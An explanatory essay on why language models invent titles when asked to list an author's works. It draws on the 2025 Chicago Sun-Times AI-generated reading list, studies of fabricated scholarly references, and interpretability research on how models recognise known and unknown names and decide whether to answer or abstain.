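# How a language model should answer when asked to list the works of an author it only partly knows

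## The question and the possible answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and it retains many of the facts in that writing. People consult it much as they would a reference book. They ask for dates, definitions and often lists, commonly a list of an author's works.

A model can easily list Jane Austen's novels, because many web pages list them. It can also easily respond when an author's name never appeared in its training text, by saying that it has no information. The request is harder when the model has only partial information about the author. Suppose that Oda Brennick, an invented novelist, has published eight books, and a user types "list her works". The model can identify Brennick as a novelist and has good reason to give a few of her titles, but it also comes up with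 a few more that sound like hers and may or may not be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a comparable example. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Why the name comes back and the books do not

A model may be able to identify Brennick but not list her works. This is probably partly because the training text mentioned her often and her lesser books rarely, so the model never stored them. There is also evidence for a second cause, which is that models store many facts they cannot retrieve.

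Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it finish the sentence or answer a question placed there. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering straight away.

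The failures were mostly of kinds that would affect questions about a minor novelist. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited fifth of pages, but 63.3% from the least visited fifth. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it, though reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Asking for an author's books usually reverses the order, because an article about a book usually goes from the book to its author ("*The Ropewalk* is a novel by Oda Brennick"). So a model might well confirm *The Ropewalk* if a user mentioned it, yet leave it out of a list.

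Letting a model reason before it answers recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for such reasoning had stored but could not recall directly. That is a large gain, though 11–12% of the facts stayed out of reach even so. These were also single facts from Wikipedia, which is about as favourable a source as a model gets. The back catalogue of a little-read novelist may be stored less well. (Recognising the name is a separate process, which researchers have traced inside a model.)

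### Basic terms

A model's *memory* here means what it can recall from training alone, without searching or reading a supplied document. When a model can't recall a title, it can still produce a plausible one. OpenAI defines *hallucinations* as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. For Brennick, *The Quiet Shore* would be a hallucination if nobody wrote a book of that name or somebody else did. OpenAI explains that a model can learn spelling thoroughly because spelling follows patterns, but a rare and arbitrary fact like a pet's birthday follows none. Titles are more like birthdays, because nobody can work out the name of Brennick's fifth book from the first four.

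*Abstention* means declining to give the whole list or one item on it because the model does not know enough, as in "I don't know what her second novel was called." Declining to name *The Salt Ledger* when the model would have got it right is *over-refusal*.

A model is well *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred titles, about eighty of them are real. A model can know very little about Brennick and still be well calibrated, as long as its confidence is low where it knows little. OpenAI notes that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

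A list can be scored on *precision*, the share of listed items that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the true items that the list contains. (Recall in this sense does not mean remembering.) If the model lists five titles and four are Brennick's, precision is 4/5, or 80%. She wrote eight books, so recall is 4/8, or 50%. Researchers often combine the two scores in *F1*, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. Here F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

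### Six ways to answer

The model has roughly six things it can do with the request.

| Answer | Sample |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't have reliable information about Oda Brennick's books." |
| Unmarked list | "Oda Brennick's works are *The Salt Ledger*, *Winter Tenants*, *A House at Low Water*, *The Ropewalk*, *Nine Evenings*, *The Harbour Light*, *Letters from the Coast* and *The Quiet Shore*." |
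| List under a general hedge | The same eight titles, then: "Some of these may be inaccurate, so please verify." |
| Partial list with confidence marks | "I'm sure of *The Salt Ledger* and *Winter Tenants*, and fairly sure of *A House at Low Water*. *The Ropewalk* is probably hers too. She wrote others that I can't name reliably." |
| Pointer to a source | "Her publisher's site or a national library catalogue should have the full list." |
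| Lookup with a search tool | "According to the library catalogue I just searched, she published these eight books: …" |

A *general hedge* is one statement of uncertainty about a whole answer that doesn't identify the doubtful items. A user who takes the sample hedge seriously has to check all eight titles, including the two that were never in doubt. A *confidence mark* is a word, number, label or colour attached to a single item. A *partial list* gives only some of the works and includes a statement that it is incomplete, which distinguishes it from a short unmarked list.

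A model can combine these answers. A pointer fits naturally after a partial list, since it covers what the list lacks. Unlike the other answers, lookup replaces the model's memory instead of reporting on it. It requires a complete source and a tool that the model may not have.

### How a list differs from a single fact

If a user asks where Brennick was born, the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, or abstains. A list of Brennick's works can be partly right, with six correct titles and two wrong ones. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes the user of a list as needing every qualifying fact and no fabricated ones. These two needs conflict, because each title the model adds may raise recall but may also lower precision.

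Models find it hard to meet both from memory. *ListQA* has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, drawn from Wikipedia tables. None of the 34 models tested scored above 37% F1 without extended reasoning. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page that held the answer, every model improved a great deal, so the models had much more trouble recalling the items than arranging them. Many of the questions are harder than a request for a bibliography, because they add filters (years, prizes, who won and who was only nominated) and tend to be about recent events. The score is therefore more useful as evidence that models recall lists poorly in general than as an estimate of how well they would list a novelist's works.

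Wrong items can also be hard to notice among right ones. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used a language model as a grader and found that, when grading a whole list at once, it tends to accept the list if most of the items look plausible. They therefore paired each listed item with its closest counterpart in the reference answer, graded the pairs one by one, and counted every unpaired item as wrong. A person who skims eight titles and recognizes five may make the same mistake as the grader that judges the whole list. But a reader can look up each title in a list separately, which is difficult with a paragraph that blends claims together.

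Looking up each title on a list exposes invented titles but not missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines this asymmetry in sets of acceptable answers that models had drawn up. It reports that reviewing models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, were six to seven times better at catching wrong additions than at catching omissions. The reviewers readily suggested additions, about one per set even when nothing was missing, but when two members were missing, they recovered them only 10–15% of the time.

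People have the same difficulty. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. They found that students, and mechanics despite their expertise, were insensitive to what such a diagram left out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which looked at AI answers about research papers, all ten experts came across some kind of incomplete answer without being prompted to look for one. The worry was that readers new to a paper could not tell that an answer had skipped an important section unless they had read the paper closely. Someone who asks for a list of Brennick's works is in much the same position, because they probably don't know the works well enough to notice the missing novel.

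### What a reader takes a list to mean

Readers may fail to notice a gap in a list, but they also have a reason to assume there is none, because of how conversation works. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as cooperative, with each side expecting the other to follow certain maxims. The first maxim of quantity is to "make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second is to give no more information than that. In Grice's example, if I am repairing a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. Similarly, a user who asks for an author's works and receives five titles will suppose that there are five.

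The maxims of quality forbid saying what one believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for. For Brennick, they conflict with the maxims of quantity, which call for eight titles when quality allows perhaps three or four. In Grice's example of such a conflict, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is plainly too vague to be useful, so the traveller concludes that the speaker does not know which town it is.

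That inference depends on the traveller seeing that the reply falls short. A reader often can't see this in a list, because three titles look the same whether the author wrote three books or thirty. Without a sign to the contrary, the reader will assume there are only three. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and an incomplete list with no caveat does so even if every title on it is real. But he also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implied meaning by adding a clause, such as the eight words "She wrote others that I can't name reliably." A refusal corresponds to what Grice called opting out, where the speaker makes plain that he will not cooperate in the way the maxim requires.

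The reader draws the inference, and needs only to treat the answer as if a cooperative speaker had given it. So it hardly matters here that Grice was describing people, or that a language model may not be cooperating with anybody in his sense.

Someone who says "list her works" may or may not want all of them. On one influential theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* credits to Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), a question denotes its true and exhaustive answer in a given situation. But some questions can be answered with less. Moyer and Syrett, in their 2019 primer *The semantics of questions*, give the example of a stranger in town who asks a local "Where can I buy a cup of coffee?" The local names one café, and the stranger prefers this to a full list. Linguists call this a *mention-some* answer. If a food blogger reviewing the town's businesses asked the same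 question, one café would not be enough.

The wording of the request gives some guidance. Xiang (2020), in *Relativized Exhaustivity*, holds that questions with a "can" of possibility allow both kinds of answer. "What can I read by Brennick?" is such a question, and one good title answers it. "List her works" has no such "can" and sounds like a request for everything. But the user may only want a novel for the train, or may be compiling a bibliography, and the model can't tell which from the wording alone. A partial list is enough for the first user, but the second also needs to be told that it is partial, so they know to keep looking.

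An invented title suits neither of them. Moyer and Syrett retell a guessing game from the linguists Klinedinst and Rothschild in which players must say who sang, and only Frank and Emilio did. A player who names those two and is "not sure" about the rest deserves the prize, but one who also adds Bill does not. The game is easier than the Brennick case because both players knew all the true names, but it suggests that people forgive "not sure" more readily than a false addition.

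### Eight candidate titles

The harm from a longer list depends on how likely each title is to be real. Suppose the model has eight candidates for Brennick's eight books, and assume for now that the probabilities below are well calibrated. The last two columns show the average results for a list that starts at the top and stops at that row.

| Candidate | Probability of being hers | True titles so far | False titles so far |
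|---|---|---|---|
| *The Salt Ledger* | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| *Winter Tenants* | 0.95 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| *A House at Low Water* | 0.85 | 2.77 | 0.23 |
| *The Ropewalk* | 0.70 | 3.47 | 0.53 |
| *Nine Evenings* | 0.45 | 3.92 | 1.08 |
| *The Harbour Light* | 0.25 | 4.17 | 1.83 |
| *Letters from the Coast* | 0.20 | 4.37 | 2.63 |
| *The Quiet Shore* | 0.10 | 4.47 | 3.53 |

The expected number of true titles in a list is the sum of each title's probability of being true, whether or not the titles are independent. A title with probability 0.85 adds 0.85 to that number and 0.15 to the expected number of false titles.

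A list of all eight titles would contain about 3.5 false ones and omit about 3.5 of Brennick's real books, so precision and recall would both be about 56%. Because the list has the right number of entries, even a user who knows that she wrote eight books would see nothing wrong. If the titles are independent, the chance that all eight are real is roughly one in 800.

A list of the first three would contain about 0.2 false titles on average and, on the same assumption, would be entirely correct 78% of the time. Precision rises to 92%, but recall drops to 35%, so more than five of the eight books are left out. Most of the false titles in the long list are in its lower half, where the last four candidates add, on average, one true title and three false ones. Whether including those four is ever worthwhile depends on how the user, or whoever scores the model, weighs a false title against a missing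 one.

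## A newspaper's list of books that did not exist

On Sunday, May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index", which contained summer recipes, hammock tips and similar features. One page, "Summer reading list for 2025", recommended fifteen books by fifteen authors, with a few lines about each book. Ten of the authors had not written the book listed under their name. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published the same supplement three days earlier.

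These authors were famous, so gaps in a model's memory are more surprising here than with an obscure novelist like Oda Brennick. Isabel Allende and Andy Weir are best-selling novelists, and Percival Everett had just won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction. The table follows the printed order and the verdicts in Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes 'Summer Reading List' of Fake Books Created With AI*. The book publicist Schmidt identifies the true author of *Migrations* in *The Curious Case of the AI-Generated Summer Reading Roundup*.

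| | Title | Credited to | Did that author write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Tidewater Dreams* | Isabel Allende | No |
| 2 | *The Last Algorithm* | Andy Weir | No |
| 3 | *Hurricane Season* | Brit Bennett | No; others have used the title |
| 4 | *The Collector's Piece* | Taylor Jenkins Reid | No |
| 5 | *Nightshade Market* | Min Jin Lee | No |
| 6 | *The Longest Day* | Rumaan Alam | No |
| 7 | *Boiling Point* | Rebecca Makkai | No |
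| 8 | *Migrations* | Maggie O'Farrell | No; Charlotte McConaghy did |
| 9 | *The Rainmakers* | Percival Everett | No |
| 10 | *Salt and Honey* | Delia Owens | No |
| 11 | *Bonjour Tristesse* | Françoise Sagan | Yes |
| 12 | *Beautiful Ruins* | Jess Walter | Yes |
| 13 | *Dandelion Wine* | Ray Bradbury | Yes |
| 14 | *Call Me by Your Name* | André Aciman | Yes |
| 15 | *Atonement* | Ian McEwan | Yes |

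That is a precision of one third. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes a public apology by Melissa Bell, who runs Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times. In it, she gave the same count of ten.

### How the list reached print

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, wrote much of the supplement for King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and puzzles to newspapers. He told The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by IBJ as *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up by AI*, that he had thought of looking at Goodreads or calling local bookstores for recommendations. He asked a chatbot instead, either ChatGPT or Claude, though he wasn't sure which. He said he normally checked such material but had missed this.

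Nobody after him caught it either. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that King apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. Two days after the story broke, it was still unclear who at King was supposed to edit him, according to the Associated Press article *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025).

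The Sun-Times's circulation department made the deal with King to save money, without involving the newsroom. A spokesman, Victor Lim, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at Chicago Public Media had reviewed the section. The company had never reviewed King's inserts because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have edited them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that its newsroom wasn't involved in the supplement either. Both papers put their own names on the cover, although each party had relied on the one before it and the first had relied on a chatbot.

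Readers in Philadelphia got the list on Thursday. The following Monday evening, a book blogger, Tina TBR, posted a photo of the page on Instagram and noted that many of the titles were fake, according to the timeline in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The Sun-Times missed the post, but the photo spread on Bluesky the next morning. When Bell saw it, she thought the photo itself was an AI-generated joke.

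King stopped working with Buscaglia, saying he had broken its policy by using AI without disclosing it. Both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions. PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* reports that the Sun-Times also promised not to charge subscribers for that edition. The paper promised to label licensed material with its origin as well, and later added a review of such material by a new standards team. Bell counted five human mistakes behind the affair, including her own quick approval of the deal with King. Her organisation had circulated a first draft of an AI policy only that year and had not finished it.

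### Why the errors were hard to see

Every name on the list belonged to a real writer, and the descriptions suited them. Weir, who wrote *The Martian* and *Project Hail Mary*, supposedly had a new thriller about a programmer who finds that an AI has become conscious. The novel made up for Alam was about guests trapped in a remote vacation compound, and its description mentioned his real *Leave the World Behind*. Readers who knew these authors slightly would have found the books more believable than readers who had never heard of them.

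A reader who didn't recognise a title could also assume it was new, since people expect new books on a summer list. According to the introduction, the titles were "new and old", and several of the false entries read like announcements of an author's latest book. The real books were all years old, going back to *Bonjour Tristesse* in 1954. They came last, so anyone reading from the top met ten false entries before the first real one. But anyone who glanced over the page would have seen *Atonement* and *Dandelion Wine* and perhaps trusted the rest. Nothing on the page distinguished the real books from the invented ones, because all the entries had the same form, with no confidence marks or even a general caveat.

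The same thing happened in the supplement's article on hammocks, which quoted a Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel found a real Mark Ellison in the area who had once written about hammocks for a tourism board. He had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia.

The chatbot also had better answers available, since its description of the invented Weir book named two real ones. Buscaglia wanted recommendations, not a bibliography, so any good book by Weir would have done. A likely explanation for the invention is that the list called for new releases, which a model knows least about because its training stops at some date. Without Buscaglia's prompt, this is a guess. If it is right, a model is much more reliable about a famous author's older books than about the newest one.

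Marking the uncertain entries might have prevented this. If the chatbot had written that it was sure of *Atonement* but did not know whether Allende had a new novel, Buscaglia would have known which entries to look up, and ten searches would have taken him a few minutes. But he might also have deleted the marks along with the rest of the chatbot's remarks and sent the list to King as it was. He said he habitually checked, but he did not this time. One incident can't show what he would have done, and experiments are needed to find out whether readers heed such marks.

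### Authors and librarians

Authors had to disown the invented books in public. Lee posted that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing it, and Makkai did the same for *Boiling Point*, as PEN America, the writers' organisation, recorded. The list also took up space that could have gone to real books. Schmidt complained that publicists constantly pitch for even a mention in a newspaper, while a full page had gone to books that did not exist.

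Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, says in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that people have been asking his library for nonexistent books since late 2022, not realising that an AI had made them up. The problem grew that summer, when patrons began to request the same false titles from the newspaper's list.

Such requests take longer than they might seem to, because a search for an invented book has no natural end. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University explains in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can't prove an article doesn't exist, only that it isn't where she would expect to find it. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent her referred to something real.

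Checking whether a famous novelist wrote a particular book is quick, because a publisher's website lists all the novelist's books. Checking a reference to an archival document is much harder. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, according to Vergano in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of those questions contain invented references, but some of the invented references are to unique historical documents, which no other catalogue would list even if they were real. The library expects to limit the time its staff spend on verification.

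Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, couldn't find two references from a medical journal article that a colleague wanted. She then checked all fourteen references, and twelve did not exist. The article's author said that she had submitted the wrong draft by mistake. AI tools had added references while she was revising, and she had kept some of them to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. Anyone who receives a list with the doubtful items unmarked is in the same position. Those items look like the others, so they stay in until somebody has time to check, and by then they may be in print.

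### False references in the scholarly literature

The summer reading list made news because it was wrong. Nobody reports on chatbots' accurate lists, so the case doesn't show how often chatbots invent titles.

Researchers have tested this directly since 2023, mostly by asking chatbots for scholarly references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date. It cites five experiments for this range, including an early one, Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). The range is too wide to give a typical rate, and the older models tested are long out of use.

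Newer models seem to invent whole references less readily. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely fabricated reference and failed every time, though its references still had extra words in the titles, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. They also describe scholarly references that, like the summer reading list, attach the names of real researchers and venues to papers that don't exist. They checked every paper from four computing conferences and found no such references in the 2021 proceedings. They found 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers, although some of the 38 were real papers under a reworded title.

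Zhao and colleagues looked for the same thing on a far larger scale, in 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before or without peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, such as websites, and a second pass corrected titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked for on Google Scholar.

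Some real references always fail such a search because they contain typing errors or come from obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate from before chatbots came into wide use, which had been fairly stable through late 2022, as their baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinations.

| Source of papers | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
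|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. The data ended in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued to December, and it isn't precise to the last few digits. It is probably still too low, because the method detects only titles that don't exist and misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

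The method can't show that a chatbot invented any particular reference. The evidence for AI as the main cause is the timing and the fact that fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more nonexistent references (a correlation of 0.44). These percentages also don't measure how often chatbots err, because they are shares of all references, including the many that people found themselves, and they leave out invented references that authors caught before submitting.

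Most of the affected papers contain only a few false references among many good ones, so the false ones are harder to notice than in an article where twelve of fourteen are false. Moderators and reviewers miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

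The false credit goes disproportionately to scholars who have already published more. When the name on an invented paper matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named on comparable real references. Often the name was invented too.

False references also make later checking less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. Someone who looks up an invented title may therefore find an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues' own count is open to the same error. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented paper that enough authors had copied would have been counted as real.

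## Knowing a name but not the works: two prompts traced inside a model

The summer reading list attributed all of its invented books to successful novelists. Research on the inner workings of language models suggests one way this can happen. Recognising a person's name may be enough to stop a model from refusing to answer, even if it can't recall what that person wrote.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not help write. When asked for one paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher who helped write the study, the model apologised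 and replied that it could not "confidently name a specific paper" of his without checking.

Both requests were easier to answer than a request for a bibliography, since any one paper would have been enough. The model still gave a false answer about the author it knew better, though its answer about the other author was safe.

### Features and attribution graphs

A language model computes each word through many layers of simple units called neurons. Looking at single neurons explains little, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million units called *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

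An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the model arrived at one word. It shows which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others, ending with the word itself. For example, in the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" the likely next word.

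The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turn some features up or down in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Refusal by default

The researchers developed their explanation of the Karpathy error using simpler questions about sport. They first gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball", though it had no information about anyone of that name. Training on text should produce this result, because such a sentence nearly always continues with a sport. When they put the question in a chat, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

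Developers train chat models to hold back in this way, and the graphs suggest how Haiku does it:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is. They push the reply towards an apology.
2. A name in the question activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The model seems to treat every name as unfamiliar at first.
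3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features from the first two steps.
4. The word "sport" has meanwhile activated features that push for the name of some sport. If the "can't answer" features are weak enough, the model gives an answer.

Batkin's name does not trigger the third step, so the model apologises. Michael Jordan's name does, and the model answers "Basketball".

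Batson's case resembled Batkin's, with two features for unknown names active and none of the "known" features. With Karpathy, several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. According to the researchers, these features suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to name. With the refusal suppressed, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

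The researchers then changed the "known" features in each of the four cases.

| Request | Original reply | Change to the "known" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Turned up | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Turned down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Turned up | A hallucination |
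| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | The ImageNet paper | Turned down substantially | Eventually a refusal |

The changes worked in both directions, which is good evidence that these features affect whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that they caused the original Karpathy error. To get interesting effects, Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by amounts large compared with their normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. A feature that can change an answer when it is altered by a large amount may matter much less at its ordinary strength, which was low in the Karpathy prompt. In one attempt, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

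The examples are also a selection, since the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common the mechanisms are. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that understanding one graph takes a few hours even when the prompt has only tens of words. In an August 2025 review of this kind of research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups report that the method has since reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. They also point out that each graph records how a model handled one prompt, not a general rule.

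Anthropic's summary attributes such errors to cases where Claude "recognizes a name but doesn't know anything else about that person". That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, since the model plainly got his field right. It may even have stored some of his papers and failed to recall them, as models often did in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. So his looks like a case of partial knowledge, much like Oda Brennick's.

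### Familiar and unfamiliar names in other models

Four months before the Anthropic study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an item as known to a model if that model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded items that fell in between.

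They then looked for features that were active almost exclusively on one of the two groups. The best ones separated the groups for all four kinds of item. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and to the song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affected refusals. When the researchers turned up the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items and also declined one about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up facts about an invented player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the other two models. As in the Anthropic study, the adjustments were large, about twice the size of the model's whole internal signal at that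 point.

The researchers found the features in a version of Gemma without chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. So chat training seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed.

The features distinguish people about whom the model can give some information from those about whom it can give none, so a partly remembered author counts as "known". Brennick, for example, would count as known to a model that could give her birthplace and nationality but couldn't name any of her novels.

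*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. Brzezinka asked each model about famous, obscure and invented people and places, including writers. Even in the smallest model, a simple measure of the spread of internal activity distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. But when Brzezinka asked each question about 42 famous athletes five times, the smallest model was right every time about none of them and the largest about 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts were 6 and 33.

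In many of the errors, the model identified the person correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A model makes the same kind of error in a bibliography when it correctly says that Brennick is a novelist and then wrongly credits her with *The Quiet Shore*.

### Abstention that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, argue that earlier work had not explained one thing. If a model carries signs that it cannot answer, why does it answer anyway? They examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each one produced the first word of its reply. At that point a model has a score for every possible next word. The researchers took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention,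 such as "Unsure":

margin = best answer score − best abstention score

The model tends to answer if the margin is zero or more and to abstain if it is negative. This rule matched the models' behavior in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for questions that had no answer, so the models carried relevant information. Even so, it was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, on average.

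The researchers traced the margin to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost stopped the models from abstaining on answerable questions. Multiplying that of the abstaining components by as much as a thousand did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

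This differs from the account of Haiku, in which refusal is on from the start and recognition has to turn it off. In the ten open models, the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention has to overcome it. The two accounts do not contradict each other outright, because the models, questions and methods all differed, and chat training may well produce different arrangements in different models.

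The two explanations suggest different repairs. If a refusal fails because the model relies on familiarity, a poor guide to whether it knows the answer, the model needs a better guide. If it already has a good guide with too little influence, a developer can give that guide more weight. Nguyen and colleagues tried the second repair by training a small network to use the components they had found to decide whether the model should answer. The network was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%.

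It is uncertain whether this would help with bibliographies. The questions in the study either had no definite answer or came with a text that didn't contain it. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. The Karpathy question is answerable, because he has written papers, but the model named the wrong one.

### A signal for each title

Suppose a model's familiarity with Oda Brennick's name were a number, say 0.9. That number would be the same for *The Salt Ledger*, which is almost certainly hers, and *The Quiet Shore*, which almost certainly isn't. On its own, it could only allow or block the whole list, so the user would get either eight unmarked titles or a refusal. A partial list with confidence marks requires a number that differs from title to title.

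Checking whether a title is familiar would catch only some errors. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to films and songs as well as to people, so a model might also detect that a title like *The Quiet Shore* is unfamiliar. But this check would have missed the error with the ImageNet paper, whose title is very familiar. It might also have missed *Migrations*, a real novel that the newspaper's list credited to the wrong novelist. To catch these errors, a model needs a signal about whether this person wrote this work.

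Some evidence suggests that models carry signals about whether individual answers are right. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the feature would distinguish them about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is useful but much weaker than the familiarity signals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger result for a Llama model. A classifier using the model's internal state predicted failed answers better than one using only the prompt. Most of that advantage remained when the researchers left out refusals and compared only right and wrong answers.

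Wrong answers about familiar people may be the hardest to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This wrong answer rests on a real connection, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text. The researchers looked for such errors in two models of about 8 billion parameters by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the question. If this greatly changed the model's predictions, they classed the error as dependent on an association with the person.

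In the Llama model, standard detection methods told these errors from correct answers only 48% to 69% of the time, little better than chance. They did so 86% to 93% of the time for errors without such an association. The associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers there and 1% for the least popular subjects. These errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers sorted them, since both depend strongly on the name. But a different test, in which the researchers disturbed the model's representation of the name itself, showed the same pattern.

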